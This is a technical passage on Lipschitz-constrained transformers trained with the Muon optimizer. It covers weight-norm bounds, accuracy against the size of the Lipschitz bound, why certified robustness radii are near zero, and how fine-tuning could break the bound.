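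They used Muon, an optimizer that keeps the spectral norm of each update at or below the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay of strength λ then limits the weight norm to 1/λ. If a matrix has a norm of at most 1/λ before a step, its norm afterwards is at most

(1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ.

Adam's updates have no such norm limit, so the same weight decay does not guarantee a bound.

The table shows how often networks with 145 million parameters correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text. The weight norms are adjusted for layer size.

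| Network | Weight norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 |
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4 |

With a weight norm limit above 1, the largest possible token size can grow from layer to layer, and the bound on attention grows with it. These bounds are probably very loose. In a test on 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But a certificate has to use the proven bound, and dividing any realistic margin by 10²⁶⁴ gives a certified radius of practically zero.

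The constrained network that matched the ordinary transformer's accuracy needed four times as many training tokens, which suggests that the constraints slow learning. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare gives weak evidence against this. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it reached a lower loss in 2,000 steps than a larger ordinary transformer did in 5,000, but Newhouse and colleagues caution that the larger model may have been poorly tuned.

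None of these transformers has a reported certified accuracy. Their bound also applies to changes in the vectors that represent words, whereas an attacker would replace whole words. Each word's vector has a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so replacing a word can move its vector by up to 2. With a bound of 10, the output could move by up to 20 on the same scale. Brau and colleagues cite work that instead certifies how many edits a text classifier can withstand.

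Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing can still provide certificates for ordinary transformers.

The bound on the Newhouse transformers depends on a norm limit that the training code applies to the weights after each step. A standard fine-tuning script would omit this limit, so the weights could grow past it. Fine-tuning without the limit might also be unstable. When Newhouse and colleagues trained the same 145-million-parameter architecture from scratch without weight limits, training failed.
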